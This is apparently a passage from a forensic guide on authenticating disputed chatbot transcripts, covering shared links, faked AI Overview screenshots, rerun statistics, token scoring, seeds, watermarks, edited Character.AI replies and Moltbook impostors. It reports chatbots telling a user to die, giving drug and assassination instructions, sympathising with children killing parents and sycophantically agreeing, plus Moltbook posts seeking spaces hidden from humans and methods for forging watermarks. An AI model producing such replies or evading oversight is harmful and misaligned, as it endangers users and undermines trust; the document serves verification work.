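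De Kraker had shown that the link couldn't settle the argument, but not that SentuBill had cheated. Other users reported similar experiences, including one who said ChatGPT had asked about health symptoms they had mentioned a week earlier. OpenAI then told Futurism that it had fixed a fault that made ChatGPT appear to start conversations. The company said this happened when the model tried to respond to a message that "didn't send properly and appeared blank", so it gave a generic reply or drew on its memory.

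OpenAI described a type of fault, not SentuBill's chat in particular, but its explanation fits the screenshot well. SentuBill was probably honest, but if OpenAI was right, the popular interpretation was wrong, because ChatGPT was replying to a blank message. Beebom's headline overstated what the company had confirmed. ChatGPT's "Yes, I did!" is also weak evidence, since chatbots often agree with whatever a question suggests.

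The same screenshot would be harder to interpret today because ChatGPT now runs scheduled tasks, so an investigator would also have to check whether the user had set one up.

### Gemini's "please die" reply

Two months later, the Reddit user dhersie posted screenshots of a conversation between their brother and Google's Gemini, along with a public link. Morales reports in *Gemini AI tells the user to die* that the brother had sent about 20 prompts on the welfare of elderly adults. Gemini then called him "a stain on the universe" and wrote, "Please die. Please." The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and the news article *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* both recorded the link, so readers could inspect the conversation.

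The link was far more useful than a screenshot of the last reply would have been, because it included the prompts. One commenter on Morales's article said that without them it was easy to imagine how somebody might have goaded Gemini into writing the reply. Readers who opened the shared page found homework questions and nothing that would have provoked abuse, so the sceptics began to ask what might be missing from the page.

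Al-Sibai reports in *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User* that some people suspected a Gem with instructions to behave badly. If Google already put the names of Gems on shared pages, this Gem's name would have appeared, but neither Al-Sibai nor Morales mentions one. Google may well have been showing the names by then. In December 2024, Android Authority's *Google may make it easier to share your custom chatbots on mobile* reported that Gemini's web version already let users share a conversation together with the Gem's instructions.

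Screenshots that Kol Tregaskes posted on X may also help test the Gem theory. According to PPC Land, they show a user answering the abusive message with "But I don't want to" and Gemini drafting more replies like it. Google lets people continue a shared chat in their own account, except when the chat was made with a Gem. If Tregaskes obtained his drafts that way, the original chat probably didn't involve a Gem. The drafts are weak evidence of how the first message came about, because the abuse was already in the context and the model may just have continued in the same tone.

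Other readers suspected that the user had spoken instructions that the page failed to transcribe, and they pointed to a stray "Listen" in the last question. That word could just as easily be the label of an audio button, copied by accident along with the question from an online test.

A tester called Liguori gave Gemini instructions that did not appear in the shared version of the conversation, according to *Gemini AI*, a blog post from the search-marketing software company SEOZoom. He suggested that the student might have done the same. Like de Kraker's video, this is evidence that someone could have staged the page, but not that anyone did.

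Google told reporters that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this was an example, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. Al-Sibai noted that the company did not blame the user. Google was in the best position to find a hidden instruction and would have had a strong motive to mention it, so the reply is probably authentic and not staged. But it is unclear from the statement whether anyone at Google had examined the full record, and a company's statement is limited evidence.

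### Genuine pages, staged conversations

Criminals have since staged conversations on genuine pages for reasons unrelated to chatbot misbehaviour. In December 2025 the cybersecurity company Kaspersky (2025) reported that scammers were buying search advertisements that led to a shared conversation on the real ChatGPT site. The scammers had prompted ChatGPT to write what looked like a guide to installing a program, then removed the rest of the dialogue. People who followed the guide infected their computers.

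Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* pointed out that a line at the top identified the page as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous user, but a hurried visitor could easily miss that line. Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, found similar pages on Claude's site, and Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes criminals misusing shared Grok conversations. All three companies sell protection against such attacks and so benefit from publicising them, but their accounts agree.

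Maharaj also found a page on ChatGPT's domain that looked like an official notice about heavy traffic rather than a conversation. An attacker had built the imitation with ChatGPT's feature for displaying code. A visitor who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong, because the domain shows which company hosts a page, not whether a user asked for the words on it.

Someone who wanted to frame a chatbot could use the same method with less effort, since ChatGPT lets users share a single reply. In the crime-story example, the user could share only the sixth turn. The reader would then find the authentic reply "Then think about who collects your daughter from school" on OpenAI's own site, but not the request to play a blackmailer, even though the user had deleted nothing. Anyone who receives a link to a single reply should ask for a link to the whole conversation.

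Shared conversations that nobody has offered as evidence are less likely to be staged, because people who don't expect journalists to read a chat have little reason to stage it for them. Fortune (2025) reviewed Grok transcripts found in Google's search results. In one, Grok explained how to make a Class A drug, and in another it gave detailed instructions for assassinating Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. Google had also indexed more than 4,500 ChatGPT conversations while OpenAI briefly let users make their links discoverable. But when the owner of a conversation is anonymous, nobody can ask them about custom instructions or missing turns.

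Such finds are also a poor guide to how often chatbots misbehave, because users choose what to share. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of the chatbot replies that Yan and colleagues collected, compared with 5.18% of those in WildChat, another collection of conversations. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep their logs.

### Preserving a link

An investigator should save a shared page before contacting anyone who might change it, including the owner, who may update or delete the link, and perhaps the company. The link also disappears if the original chat is deleted in ChatGPT or Claude, or if any part of the chat is lost in Gemini. The investigator should therefore ask the owner to keep the conversation as well as the link.

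It helps to open the link in a private browser window, where the investigator isn't logged in, and to write down the full address and the time. A screen recording can show the address bar, a reload of the page and then the conversation from top to bottom. Some material stays hidden until the reader clicks on it, so an investigator should expand every collapsed panel before saving the page as a file. Yan and colleagues, for example, had to program their browser to open Claude's reasoning before they could collect it.

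When a reader replies to a shared ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI saves a private copy in the reader's account, which remains even if the owner deletes the link. Gemini works similarly, except for chats made with Gems. Claude's shared chats are view-only. Anyone who continues a chat to get a copy should keep the added message short and harmless, and note exactly where the original ended.

Because the investigator holds all of these copies, a reader may suspect that the investigator altered them. Publishing a hash of the saved file (a short code that changes if any part of the file changes) straight away would show that the file has stayed the same since then, but not that it matched the company's page in the first place.

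A third-party archive can preserve the contents of a shared link. When someone submits the link's address to a service such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the service fetches the page from the company's server and stores it with the date and time, so neither the accuser nor the investigator handles the text. If the owner later updates the link, anyone can compare the two versions, and if the owner deletes it, the archived copy may be all that is left. A second capture after any update is worthwhile because each capture records only what the page contained at that moment.

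An archived copy will lack anything the company left off the page, such as custom instructions, discarded branches and deleted turns. It may also lack the conversation itself, because chat pages often load their text with a program that runs after the page opens, and an archive does not always run it correctly. Yan and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to find the addresses of shared conversations, but they collected the text by opening each page in an automated browser. An investigator should read through the archived copy while the original is still available, and try a different archive if anything is missing.

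Relying on a single host is risky. ShareGPT, the browser extension people used before OpenAI had its own shared links, gathered over 400,000 conversations. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes it as no longer active. About 90,000 of the conversations survive in a published dataset.

Archiving also takes control away from the person who shared the chat. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* warns that turning off a link does not remove other people's copies, and that archive services are not bound by Anthropic's request that search engines not list the page. If a conversation contains someone's medical history or suicidal thoughts, the investigator should get that person's consent before submitting it to a public archive. If they refuse, a second person can open the link independently and keep a private copy.

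## Faked screenshots and the test of running the prompt again, from 2024

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the US AI Overviews, summaries by a language model that appear above the ordinary search results. About a week later people were sharing screenshots of absurd and sometimes dangerous overviews, some of them fake. Google advised anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. Sceptics had already tried this with Bing in 2023, and it is still the first thing most people do with a suspicious transcript. The test is easy, but failing to reproduce a response usually proves much less than people think.

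### Glue, rocks and a dog in a hot car

The best-known error came from a search about cheese that wouldn't stick to pizza. The overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. Another overview recommended eating rocks. Google acknowledged both errors in a blog post on 30 May. It attributed the glue advice to a discussion forum and the rock advice to satire that had also appeared on a geological software company's website.

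In the same post, Google wrote that other reported overviews, on topics including leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, "never appeared". The dog result had spread through a screenshot from the X user napalmtrees, showing an overview that described leaving a dog in a hot car as always safe and credited the Beatles with a hit song about it. Walker (2024), in *Google Search AI Overviews / Gemini AI Overview*, recorded over 51,000 likes for this image in a day. The glue screenshot got 106,000 in two days.

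Looking for the source would have helped a reader tell these two apart when their silliness could not, because overviews draw on web pages that other people can also find. The Reddit comment about glue exists, but the Beatles song doesn't. A missing source is only grounds for doubt, though, because an overview can also go wrong without a bad source. Upworthy's *A factual Google search about Maria Von Trapp* describes one that got the singer's marital history wrong even though Wikipedia had it right.

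How far to trust Google's denial is a harder question. Google presumably had records that could settle the matter, but the post didn't explain how the company knew that the results had never appeared. 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* called the post damage control, full of huge claims with nothing to back them up. An earlier statement, which Google sent to the technology site Neowin, was more cautious and referred to examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Those are very different things, and the statement did not sort the examples into one or the other. In Google's favour, it admitted to glue and rocks in the same post, which a company set on denying everything would not have done. (The results it denied were also the ones that could have got someone killed.)

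### What news outlets published

According to a Community Note from 24 May, the New York Times published an altered image of a search answer as real, then soon issued a correction. The person who first posted the image had altered it, according to the note, which doesn't name the search. Community Notes are corrections that users of X write and rate, and other users rated this one helpful. It is preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024).

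Other outlets handled the fakes less well. Neowin's *Google's new AI Overviews in Search are already generating major factual errors* reported the dog result as real. Neowin later added Google's statement about doctored examples to the top of the article but left the dog result below it, without telling readers that it was disputed.

Another screenshot showed an overview responding to "I'm feeling depressed" by suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza, eat rocks* printed it with the word "appeared" and a warning that the site could not verify the posts. The warning was honest, but it applied equally to the glue result, so it didn't help readers tell the real result from the fake. Quartz attributed the bridge suggestion to AI Overviews, then quoted Google's denial of the depression results a few paragraphs later without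 connecting the two. In September, almost four months after the episode, another note in the Birdwatch Archive was still labelling an image on X as doctored and linking to a Snopes fact-check about Google and feeling depressed.

Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* argued that the fakes hardly mattered, because once Google was recommending that people eat rocks, nearly any screenshot seemed plausible. That explains why good journalists were fooled. But plausibility is a poor rule for deciding what to print, since each fake makes the next one easier to believe.

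### Following Google's advice

By the time Google told people to repeat the search, it had already changed the product. The same post lists some of more than a dozen technical improvements, including limits on satire, on forum material and on which searches produce an overview. Someone who followed the advice that evening and asked about eating rocks could easily have found no such answer and decided that the genuine screenshot was a hoax.

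Platformer's reporter had confirmed the rock advice first-hand and found it gone within days. *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Google acted immediately to stop an overview that called Barack Obama a Muslim president, because it violated the company's policies. Companies are likely to remove the worst answers soonest, so running the prompt again is least reliable as a test of the most serious accusations.

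When two newsrooms repeated the glue search in June, Fortune (2024) got no overview, while The Verge still got glue, this time citing news coverage of the glue episode. The Verge's result was a real failure by Google, but it didn't reproduce the original event, because that coverage didn't exist when the first person searched. Publicity can also correct an answer. When Upworthy's writer repeated her search about Maria von Trapp, the overview was right and cited her own article.

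A tester also has to decide what counts as the same answer. O'Brien's colleagues at the Associated Press asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat and sent the overview to Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist, who found that it left out potentially life-saving information. A week later the same question produced different text, which Aime also found problematic. A tester would have recorded a failure to reproduce if comparing the wording, but a success if comparing the fault. Comparing the fault is usually fairer, but the tester should choose the standard before looking at the results.

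Quiet fixes have continued to complicate the test of running a prompt again. In 2025 a Google AI overview gave 2024 as the current year when asked "Is it 2025?" Google soon claimed a fix, but TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that it worked only some of the time. In June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), Digital Trends retried searches in which overviews had presented horror fiction as fact. Some answers now carried the label "fictional", but nobody outside Google could be sure whether the company had changed something or the answers varied from one search to the next.

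The Guardian ran into both problems when it investigated Google's AI overviews about health. The newspaper found that the same search could give different summaries at different times, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian*. Google objected that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but did not call them fake. It then removed overviews from some of the medical searches, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026), and told the Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals. Like Microsoft's limits on Bing in 2023, the removals suggest that the reported outputs were genuine, but they also prevent readers from checking by running those searches again.

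### How many tries it takes

Suppose nothing has changed since the original conversation, and the chatbot gives the disputed kind of reply with probability p each time the prompt is run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all fail to produce it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a chatbot gives a particular reply once in 1,000 tries on average, a tester who runs the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs 2,995 runs, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is at most 0.05. For rare replies, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the reply's probability.

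A hundred failures to reproduce a reply can be weak evidence that a screenshot is fake. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that the screenshot is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and assumes that a fake reply never turns up in tests. If the screenshot is fake, 100 failures are certain. If it is genuine and p, the chance of getting the reply on each run, is 1/1,000, the probability of 100 failures is 0.905. By Bayes' rule, the failures lower the probability that the screenshot is genuine from 50% to 0.905 / (0.905 + 1), or 47.5%.

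| How often the reply occurs | Chance that 100 tries all miss it | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Probability that the screenshot is genuine after 100 misses, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | under 0.01% | 29 | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 36.6% | 299 | 26.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 2,995 | 47.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 29,956 | 49.7% |

The tester doesn't know p. If it is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, then 100 failures lower the probability that the screenshot is genuine from 50% to about 33%. Nearly all of that drop comes from ruling out the 1-in-10 rate. A run of failures is therefore good evidence against the claim that a chatbot "always" does something, but poor evidence against the claim that it did it once.

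Rare replies matter because chatbots and search engines have so many users. Google reported that overviews had violated its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries. A tester who ran a few hundred searches would almost certainly see no violations. At a rate of one in 7 million, a billion unique queries would include about 143, and those are the ones that people screenshot. This rate covers all queries, so it can't be used as p for any particular one. A query that has produced a very bad answer once may well do so again far more often than one time in 7 million.

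Ordinary factual errors are much more common. A study covered in Popular Science's *Study* found that overviews were accurate about nine times in ten. A screenshot of an overview that gives a wrong date therefore needs little supporting evidence, while a screenshot of an overview that encourages suicide needs more.

### What changes between the original and the repeat

The arithmetic above assumes the tester is repeating the same experiment. If an important condition differs, p may have been one in five for the user but zero for the tester, who would then learn no more from 3,000 tries than from three.

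With a chatbot, the biggest difference between the original conversation and a rerun is often the missing earlier turns. In the crime-story example, just before the threat, the user wrote that they would call the police in the morning. Someone who types that into a new chat will probably get an offer of help. Custom instructions, memories and uploaded files can matter as much, and the tester usually has none of them.

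The tester may also get a different model under the same product name, because of an update or a different subscription plan. Developers can often request a fixed version of a model through a company's programming interface, which helps avoid changes from updates. But such a request doesn't normally include the app's system prompt, and leaving that out can also change the answer. A chatbot that searches the web may now find articles about the incident.

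Running the prompt again is a better test when done in the accuser's own account. The investigator can ask the accuser to record the screen while opening the original chat, going back to the message that produced the disputed reply and requesting new replies. This keeps the earlier turns and most of the personal settings, but it cannot restore a retired model or a memory that has since changed. An accuser may refuse simply to protect their privacy.

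Whoever does the test should report how many times they tried, when, with which model and settings, and what they decided beforehand to count as a match. Otherwise, "We couldn't reproduce it" could mean 10,000 runs by engineers with the full context or two searches on a phone.

### What a successful repeat shows

If a tester runs the prompt again and gets the same kind of reply, the product can produce it. This refutes the objection that no commercial chatbot would ever write such a thing, but it doesn't show that the chatbot wrote the reply in the screenshot.

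The earlier calculation assumed that tests never reproduce the behaviour shown in a fake, so reproducing it even once would prove the screenshot genuine. That can't be right, because a forger may imitate something the chatbot really does. Suppose instead that half of all forgers copy known behaviour, which turns up in tests as often as a genuine reply would, and half invent something impossible. A successful test is then twice as likely for a genuine screenshot as for a fake, at any low rate p, and it raises the probability that the screenshot is genuine from 50% to about 67%. If every forger copied known behaviour, a successful test wouldn't change the probability at all.

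If a tester sends a plain question 200 times and gets three replies that encourage self-harm, the company has a problem even if the original screenshot was faked. The estimated rate of such replies is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. For a newspaper story about the product, this result is better evidence than any screenshot, but it is only background in a lawsuit over what the chatbot told one person on one night.

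### Scoring the words under the model

Running a prompt again will almost never reproduce a particular long reply. If a reply had 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, the whole text would have a probability of about one in 10³⁰. But someone with access to the model can use it to compute how probable the disputed text was.

The tester gives the model the conversation up to the disputed reply and records the probability of the reply's first token. They then add that token to the context, record the probability of the next one, and continue to the end of the reply. The reply's overall probability means little without a comparison, so the tester also has the model generate perhaps 1,000 new replies from the same context and scores them the same way. If the disputed reply is far less probable than nearly all of them, allowing for length, this model probably did not write it in this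 context.

Checking the probability that the model gave each token works best on long passages that a person wrote from scratch, because people choose words that a model would rarely pick. It is bad at catching small edits. A forger might insert "not" where the model gave it a probability of 1%, but a genuine reply of several hundred tokens will often contain a few choices that unlikely. The evidence is clearer when the operator has set the software to discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, because a reply that contains a discarded token can't have come from that setup.

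An instruction missing from the transcript can make an authentic reply look forged. A blackmail threat would be very improbable in a chat about accounts, but quite likely in one where the user had asked for a villain. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning. A forger can also get a high probability for a false reply by having the same model write it.

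For a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, only the company and people it gives access can run this test properly. Outsiders can run it on an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download, if they have the hardware and know which version replied. They can't use an open model to test a transcript from a closed one, because text that is improbable under one model may be likely under the other.

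### Re-computing the reply from its seed

A chatbot makes its random choices using a formula that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. Anyone who has the seed, the model, the complete context and the settings can work out which token the software should have picked at each step.

Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 70% and "no" with probability 30%. The software picks "yes" if its random number is below 0.7 and "no" otherwise. If the seed gives 0.42, the software picks "yes", so a transcript with "no" in that position is wrong, even though "no" was a plausible reply.

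This catches small edits that scoring misses. If a forger replaces one token, the random number at that position still selects the original token. If the forger deletes a word and the software uses one random number per token, every later token is paired with the wrong number, which causes mismatches throughout the rest of the reply.

Rounding, which caused the differing replies in the Thinking Machines experiment, is the main technical obstacle. If a tester regenerates the whole reply, rounding may change one token where two were almost tied, and the text then differs from there on. It's better to feed in the disputed reply one token at a time, as in scoring, and check each token given the ones before it. A rounding error then causes one mismatch instead of hundreds. The tester still has to tolerate occasional mismatches at near-ties, so a forger could make small changes at those points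 without being detected.

Usually only the company can re-compute a closed model's reply, and only if it recorded the seed and kept the old model. A company that kept both probably kept the reply too, and could look it up. Re-computation is more useful to an outside auditor who suspects that the company altered its log. The auditor would need access to the model and some assurance that the company had fixed the seed in advance, rather than searching for one that gave a convenient answer.

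Someone who runs an open model themselves can publish the seed with the transcript, so that anyone else can run the prompt again and check that the output matches. That person could still have tried 500 seeds and published the worst result, so they should also report the number of attempts.

### Watermarks, including forged ones

Checking a text watermark doesn't require the original context, so watermarks are attractive when only the reply survives. OpenAI's textGrain is one design. A simpler design shows why watermarks work and how people can forge them.

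At each step, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the model's vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and makes green tokens slightly more likely. A reader doesn't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of text without the watermark, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about seven, so the chance of finding 140 or more is around one in 100 million.

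The same count is almost useless for a single sentence. If the blackmailer's threat has 11 tokens, at least eight would be green by chance about one time in nine. All 11 would be green in one of every 2,048 unwatermarked sentences of that length, which is too often for anyone screening thousands of posts.

A forger can learn the pattern without stealing the key. They ask the chatbot for a lot of text and look for tokens that follow a given token more often than in ordinary writing. These tokens are probably green. The forger then writes a false reply, or has another model write one, using green tokens wherever the meaning allows. The result can pass the detector although the watermarked chatbot never produced it. A longer or more complicated key pattern makes this harder, because the forger needs more text to learn it.

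Public access to a detector makes forgery even easier, because a forger can keep changing words until the text passes. Restricting access, as OpenAI does, reduces that risk but excludes most of the journalists and accused users who would want to run the test. Digital signatures avoid this trade-off. With a watermark like this one, anyone who holds the detection key can also produce watermarked text. If the company were accused of inventing the reply, a positive result from its own detector therefore couldn't settle the dispute.

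The detector has nothing to find in text older than the watermark, so a negative result on a ChatGPT transcript from 2024 means nothing.

### Asking the chatbot whether it wrote the text

People often paste a disputed reply into a chatbot and ask, "Did you write this?" OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT can't reliably tell and may make up an answer, and that its answers "are not reliable evidence of authorship".

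Like Bing in 2023, the model normally has no record of what it has written to other people. Asking it whether it wrote the disputed words doesn't make it run the scoring test described above. It would have computed probabilities for those words only in the new context, where they are part of the user's message, and it can't reliably report those numbers in conversation. Its reply depends heavily on how the user asks. "You wrote this, didn't you?" invites a yes, and an accusation of forgery may well get an apology or a denial.

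Suppose a chatbot, when asked whether it wrote a text, answers yes for 80% of the texts it wrote and 80% of the texts it didn't. A yes is then no evidence that it wrote the text. For the answer to count as evidence, someone would have to test the chatbot on many texts of known origin, with the question worded the same way, and show that the two rates differ. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the model.

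A chatbot with a memory feature that searches the account holder's past chats might find the conversation. The evidence is then the conversation itself, which the account holder can open directly. If the chatbot finds nothing, the account holder may have deleted the chat, or the search may have missed it.

Asking an AI system whether a picture is genuine is no safer. The fact-checking charity Full Fact used Google's image search tool to search frames from an almost certainly AI-generated video of supposedly destroyed Russian warplanes. Its article *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports that the searches produced several different AI overviews, none of which mentioned that the footage wasn't real.

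## Rewritten replies and editable log files, from 2024

Editing a chat page in a browser doesn't change the company's copy. But on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, users could change the conversation itself by rewriting a character's reply after it arrived. People writing stories with a character have innocent reasons to do this, such as fixing a name or steering the plot. As a result, even an accurate copy of a chat can contain lines that the user wrote under the chatbot's name.

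### Edited replies on Character.AI

The editing feature became a public issue in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* reports that Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said an internal investigation had found "a number of instances" in which the user rewrote replies to make them explicit. Ruoti said the user had written the most sexually graphic replies.

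Character.AI could check this claim in its own records, and it had an obvious reason to want it to be true. Ruoti's claim covered only explicit replies. Garcia had also described her son's last exchange with the chatbot, in which it asked him to "come home", and the statement CBS quoted doesn't dispute that exchange.

A rewritten reply also affects later ones, because the new wording becomes part of the context. If a user makes a mild reply explicit and the character's next message is explicit too, the model did write the second message, but the user's edit helped to produce it. Checking the log would not settle the resulting dispute, in which a company could fairly point to the edit and a parent could fairly answer that the model should not have played along with a child.

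Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. In one chat they cited, a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, and the chatbot sympathised with children who kill their parents. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* reports that Character.AI labels rewritten replies "edited", and that the families' lawyers said nobody had edited the chats cited in the suit. The company declined to comment on the case, so reporters had only the families' account of the logs.

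The "edited" label is useful if an investigator can watch the chat load from the company's server. If a reply loads without the label, the user probably didn't edit it. A screenshot is much weaker evidence because a user can crop the label out or delete it from the page first. The label also doesn't show the original reply, or whether the user corrected a comma or added a threat.

Days after the Texas suit, Character.AI announced new protections for teenagers. According to OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*, one of these stopped minors from editing replies, which had let users add material that the service might otherwise block. The change was meant to improve safety, but it also made later logs from minors' accounts easier to trust. It didn't help with older chats, or with teenagers who had registered as adults. Users reported their own ages,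 according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*.

Users could also alter a Character.AI conversation by deleting individual messages. Someone could remove their own request for a cruel reply, for example, and leave the reply. Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, examined six AI companion apps and found that only Character.AI allowed this. The server no longer sent deleted messages to the app, and the app kept no chats on the phone that an investigator could compare. The researchers couldn't tell whether the company still had the deleted messages in a backup.

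### Turns that no model wrote

Software developers can give almost any model a conversation history containing replies it never wrote. A developer who uses a model through a company's programming interface usually sends the whole conversation with every request, labelling each message "user" or "assistant" (the usual label for the model). The model treats any text labelled "assistant" as its own earlier reply, whether the developer copied it from a real reply, took it from a different model or typed it in.

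Developers write or edit assistant turns for ordinary reasons. They may add sample answers to show the model what format to use, or shorten old replies to save money. An assistant turn that no model wrote is therefore not in itself a sign of fraud, but it can badly mislead someone who reads the log as a record of a real conversation.

Suppose a developer writes a chat history in which the assistant threatens a user's daughter, then sends it to the model with a new user message asking, "Why did you say that?" The model may well apologise. The company could truthfully confirm that its model wrote the apology, and most readers would conclude that the model wrote the threat too.

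An investigator who receives such a log should ask for the separate requests and responses. The model wrote the text in the responses, so an assistant turn that appears in a request but matches no earlier response came from somewhere else.

The "user" label can also mislead. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Its main agent can start helper agents, and a helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions "user". Somebody reading only that transcript could easily blame a person for the main agent's request.

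### Encrypted reasoning

Some models return encrypted reasoning, which is harder to forge than the rest of their output. Companies often don't release all of the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Gruber and Hilgert describe how Claude and Gemini return a summary and a "thought signature", an encrypted representation of the reasoning. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, also found encrypted reasoning in the logs of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

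The developer's software can send the encrypted block back with the next request so the model can pick up its earlier reasoning. If the encryption includes a check against tampering, the company can recognise a block its own system produced and reject one somebody made up. Outsiders can't run this check because they don't have the key.

The visible answer is less well protected. Zhu and colleagues found it stored as ordinary text in the coding agents' logs, so a forger could rewrite it and leave the encrypted block untouched. A company willing to decrypt the block might then find reasoning that led to a refusal next to an answer that complied. That would be good grounds for suspicion, but not proof. Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that models' reasoning often omits what influenced their answers.

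### People posing as bots on Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, a Reddit-style forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents, many of them running on OpenClaw. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete, though some of the supposed agents were people.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared screenshots of a post that called for private spaces where humans couldn't watch the bots. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, said he had posed as an agent and written a popular manifesto about the end of the "age of humans". (A claim to have faked a famous post deserves the same checking as the post, since it also brings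 attention.)

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, found that a person could easily pose as an agent on Moltbook by publishing a post through an ordinary web request. The site had no way of checking whether an AI was involved. Its database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, roughly 88 agents for each.

Wiz also found that anyone could edit existing posts on the site, and confirmed this by changing one. Moltbook fixed the flaw early on 1 February. Until then, seeing a post on the genuine site did not prove that the named account had written its text.

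In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how many accounts people were steering. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li measured the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours also averages four hours but scores well over 1.

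Li could score 9,838 accounts, and classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each. None of the six came from a clearly autonomous account, but this result is limited because one fell in the middle range and Li couldn't classify another two by their timing.

Timing is also an indirect sign of who wrote something. An agent may post irregularly because its owner's computer was off, and a person can write a manifesto and have software publish it on schedule. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents needed new login details. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, against 36.9% overall, and Li inferred that people had reconnected them. But Li also reports that the autonomous share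 rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents needing no manual reconfiguration. Those explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown doesn't validate the method as well as Li suggests.

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, with people steering about 15–20% of active posters to some degree. It based this on posting patterns and what accounts disclosed in their profiles. The two studies covered different accounts and defined human involvement differently, so the true share is uncertain.

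Even a post written by a real agent can be weak evidence of how agents behave when left alone. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a passage in which MIT Technology Review called even the bots' own posts "more puppetry than autonomy", because people set the agents up and told them how to behave. To learn what an owner had asked for, an investigator would need the agent's files, which are usually on the owner's computer.

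### Inside a ChatGPT export

An ordinary ChatGPT user can download a far more detailed record than a shared link provides. The export is in JSON, a text format that labels every value, so anyone can read it in a text editor. Moore and colleagues, who processed the exports of many of their participants, explain that each conversation is a branching tree stored under the label "mapping". Each point in the tree, called a node, typically contains one message and the identifier of the node before it, its parent.

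If the user asked for a second version of a reply, both versions have the same parent. Tools such as web search can also add nodes. The file may name a "current node". The investigator recovers the branch that ends there by following the parent links back to the start of the conversation.

If the file had no current node listed, Moore and colleagues followed the deepest branch. That rule is sensible for analysing hundreds of thousands of messages, but someone investigating a single reply should read every branch, because the deepest one may be where the user carried on after the incident.

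Some nodes carry a flag that hides them from the on-screen conversation. They typically contain system messages, tool results or other context, and can influence the visible reply. Moore and colleagues left these nodes out of their analysis, but an investigator should read them first because they may contain the instruction that explains a strange answer.

Exports also include the time of each message and the exact model, such as gpt-5. Ten of the 19 people in the study supplied their chats as JSON, one as a web page, and eight as PDFs or Word documents. The PDFs had no message times, so an accuser who has only a PDF should request the export while the account still exists.

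The custom instructions in an export may not be the ones that applied to an old chat. OpenAI's help page says both that changes take effect immediately in existing conversations and that they affect only future ones. It also advises users who want to remove instructions from past conversations to clear those conversations, which suggests that ChatGPT stores a copy of the instructions with each chat. An investigator should look for that copy among the hidden nodes instead of relying on the current settings.

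A separate file lists the user's shared links. According to OpenAI's *Data Export*, each entry gives the link's identifier, the conversation's identifier, the title and whether the link is anonymous. OpenAI says personal exports currently leave out scheduled tasks, so a message that ChatGPT sent on a schedule could appear in the export without the task that triggered it. Users of ChatGPT Business workspaces have no data export.

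### Copies on phones and computers

If a user edits an export, the original words may survive in another copy. Earlier research summarised by Gruber and Hilgert found that ChatGPT's Android app stored conversations in a database and its iPhone app stored them in JSON files. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) describes using standard forensic tools to extract chat logs and metadata on a PC.

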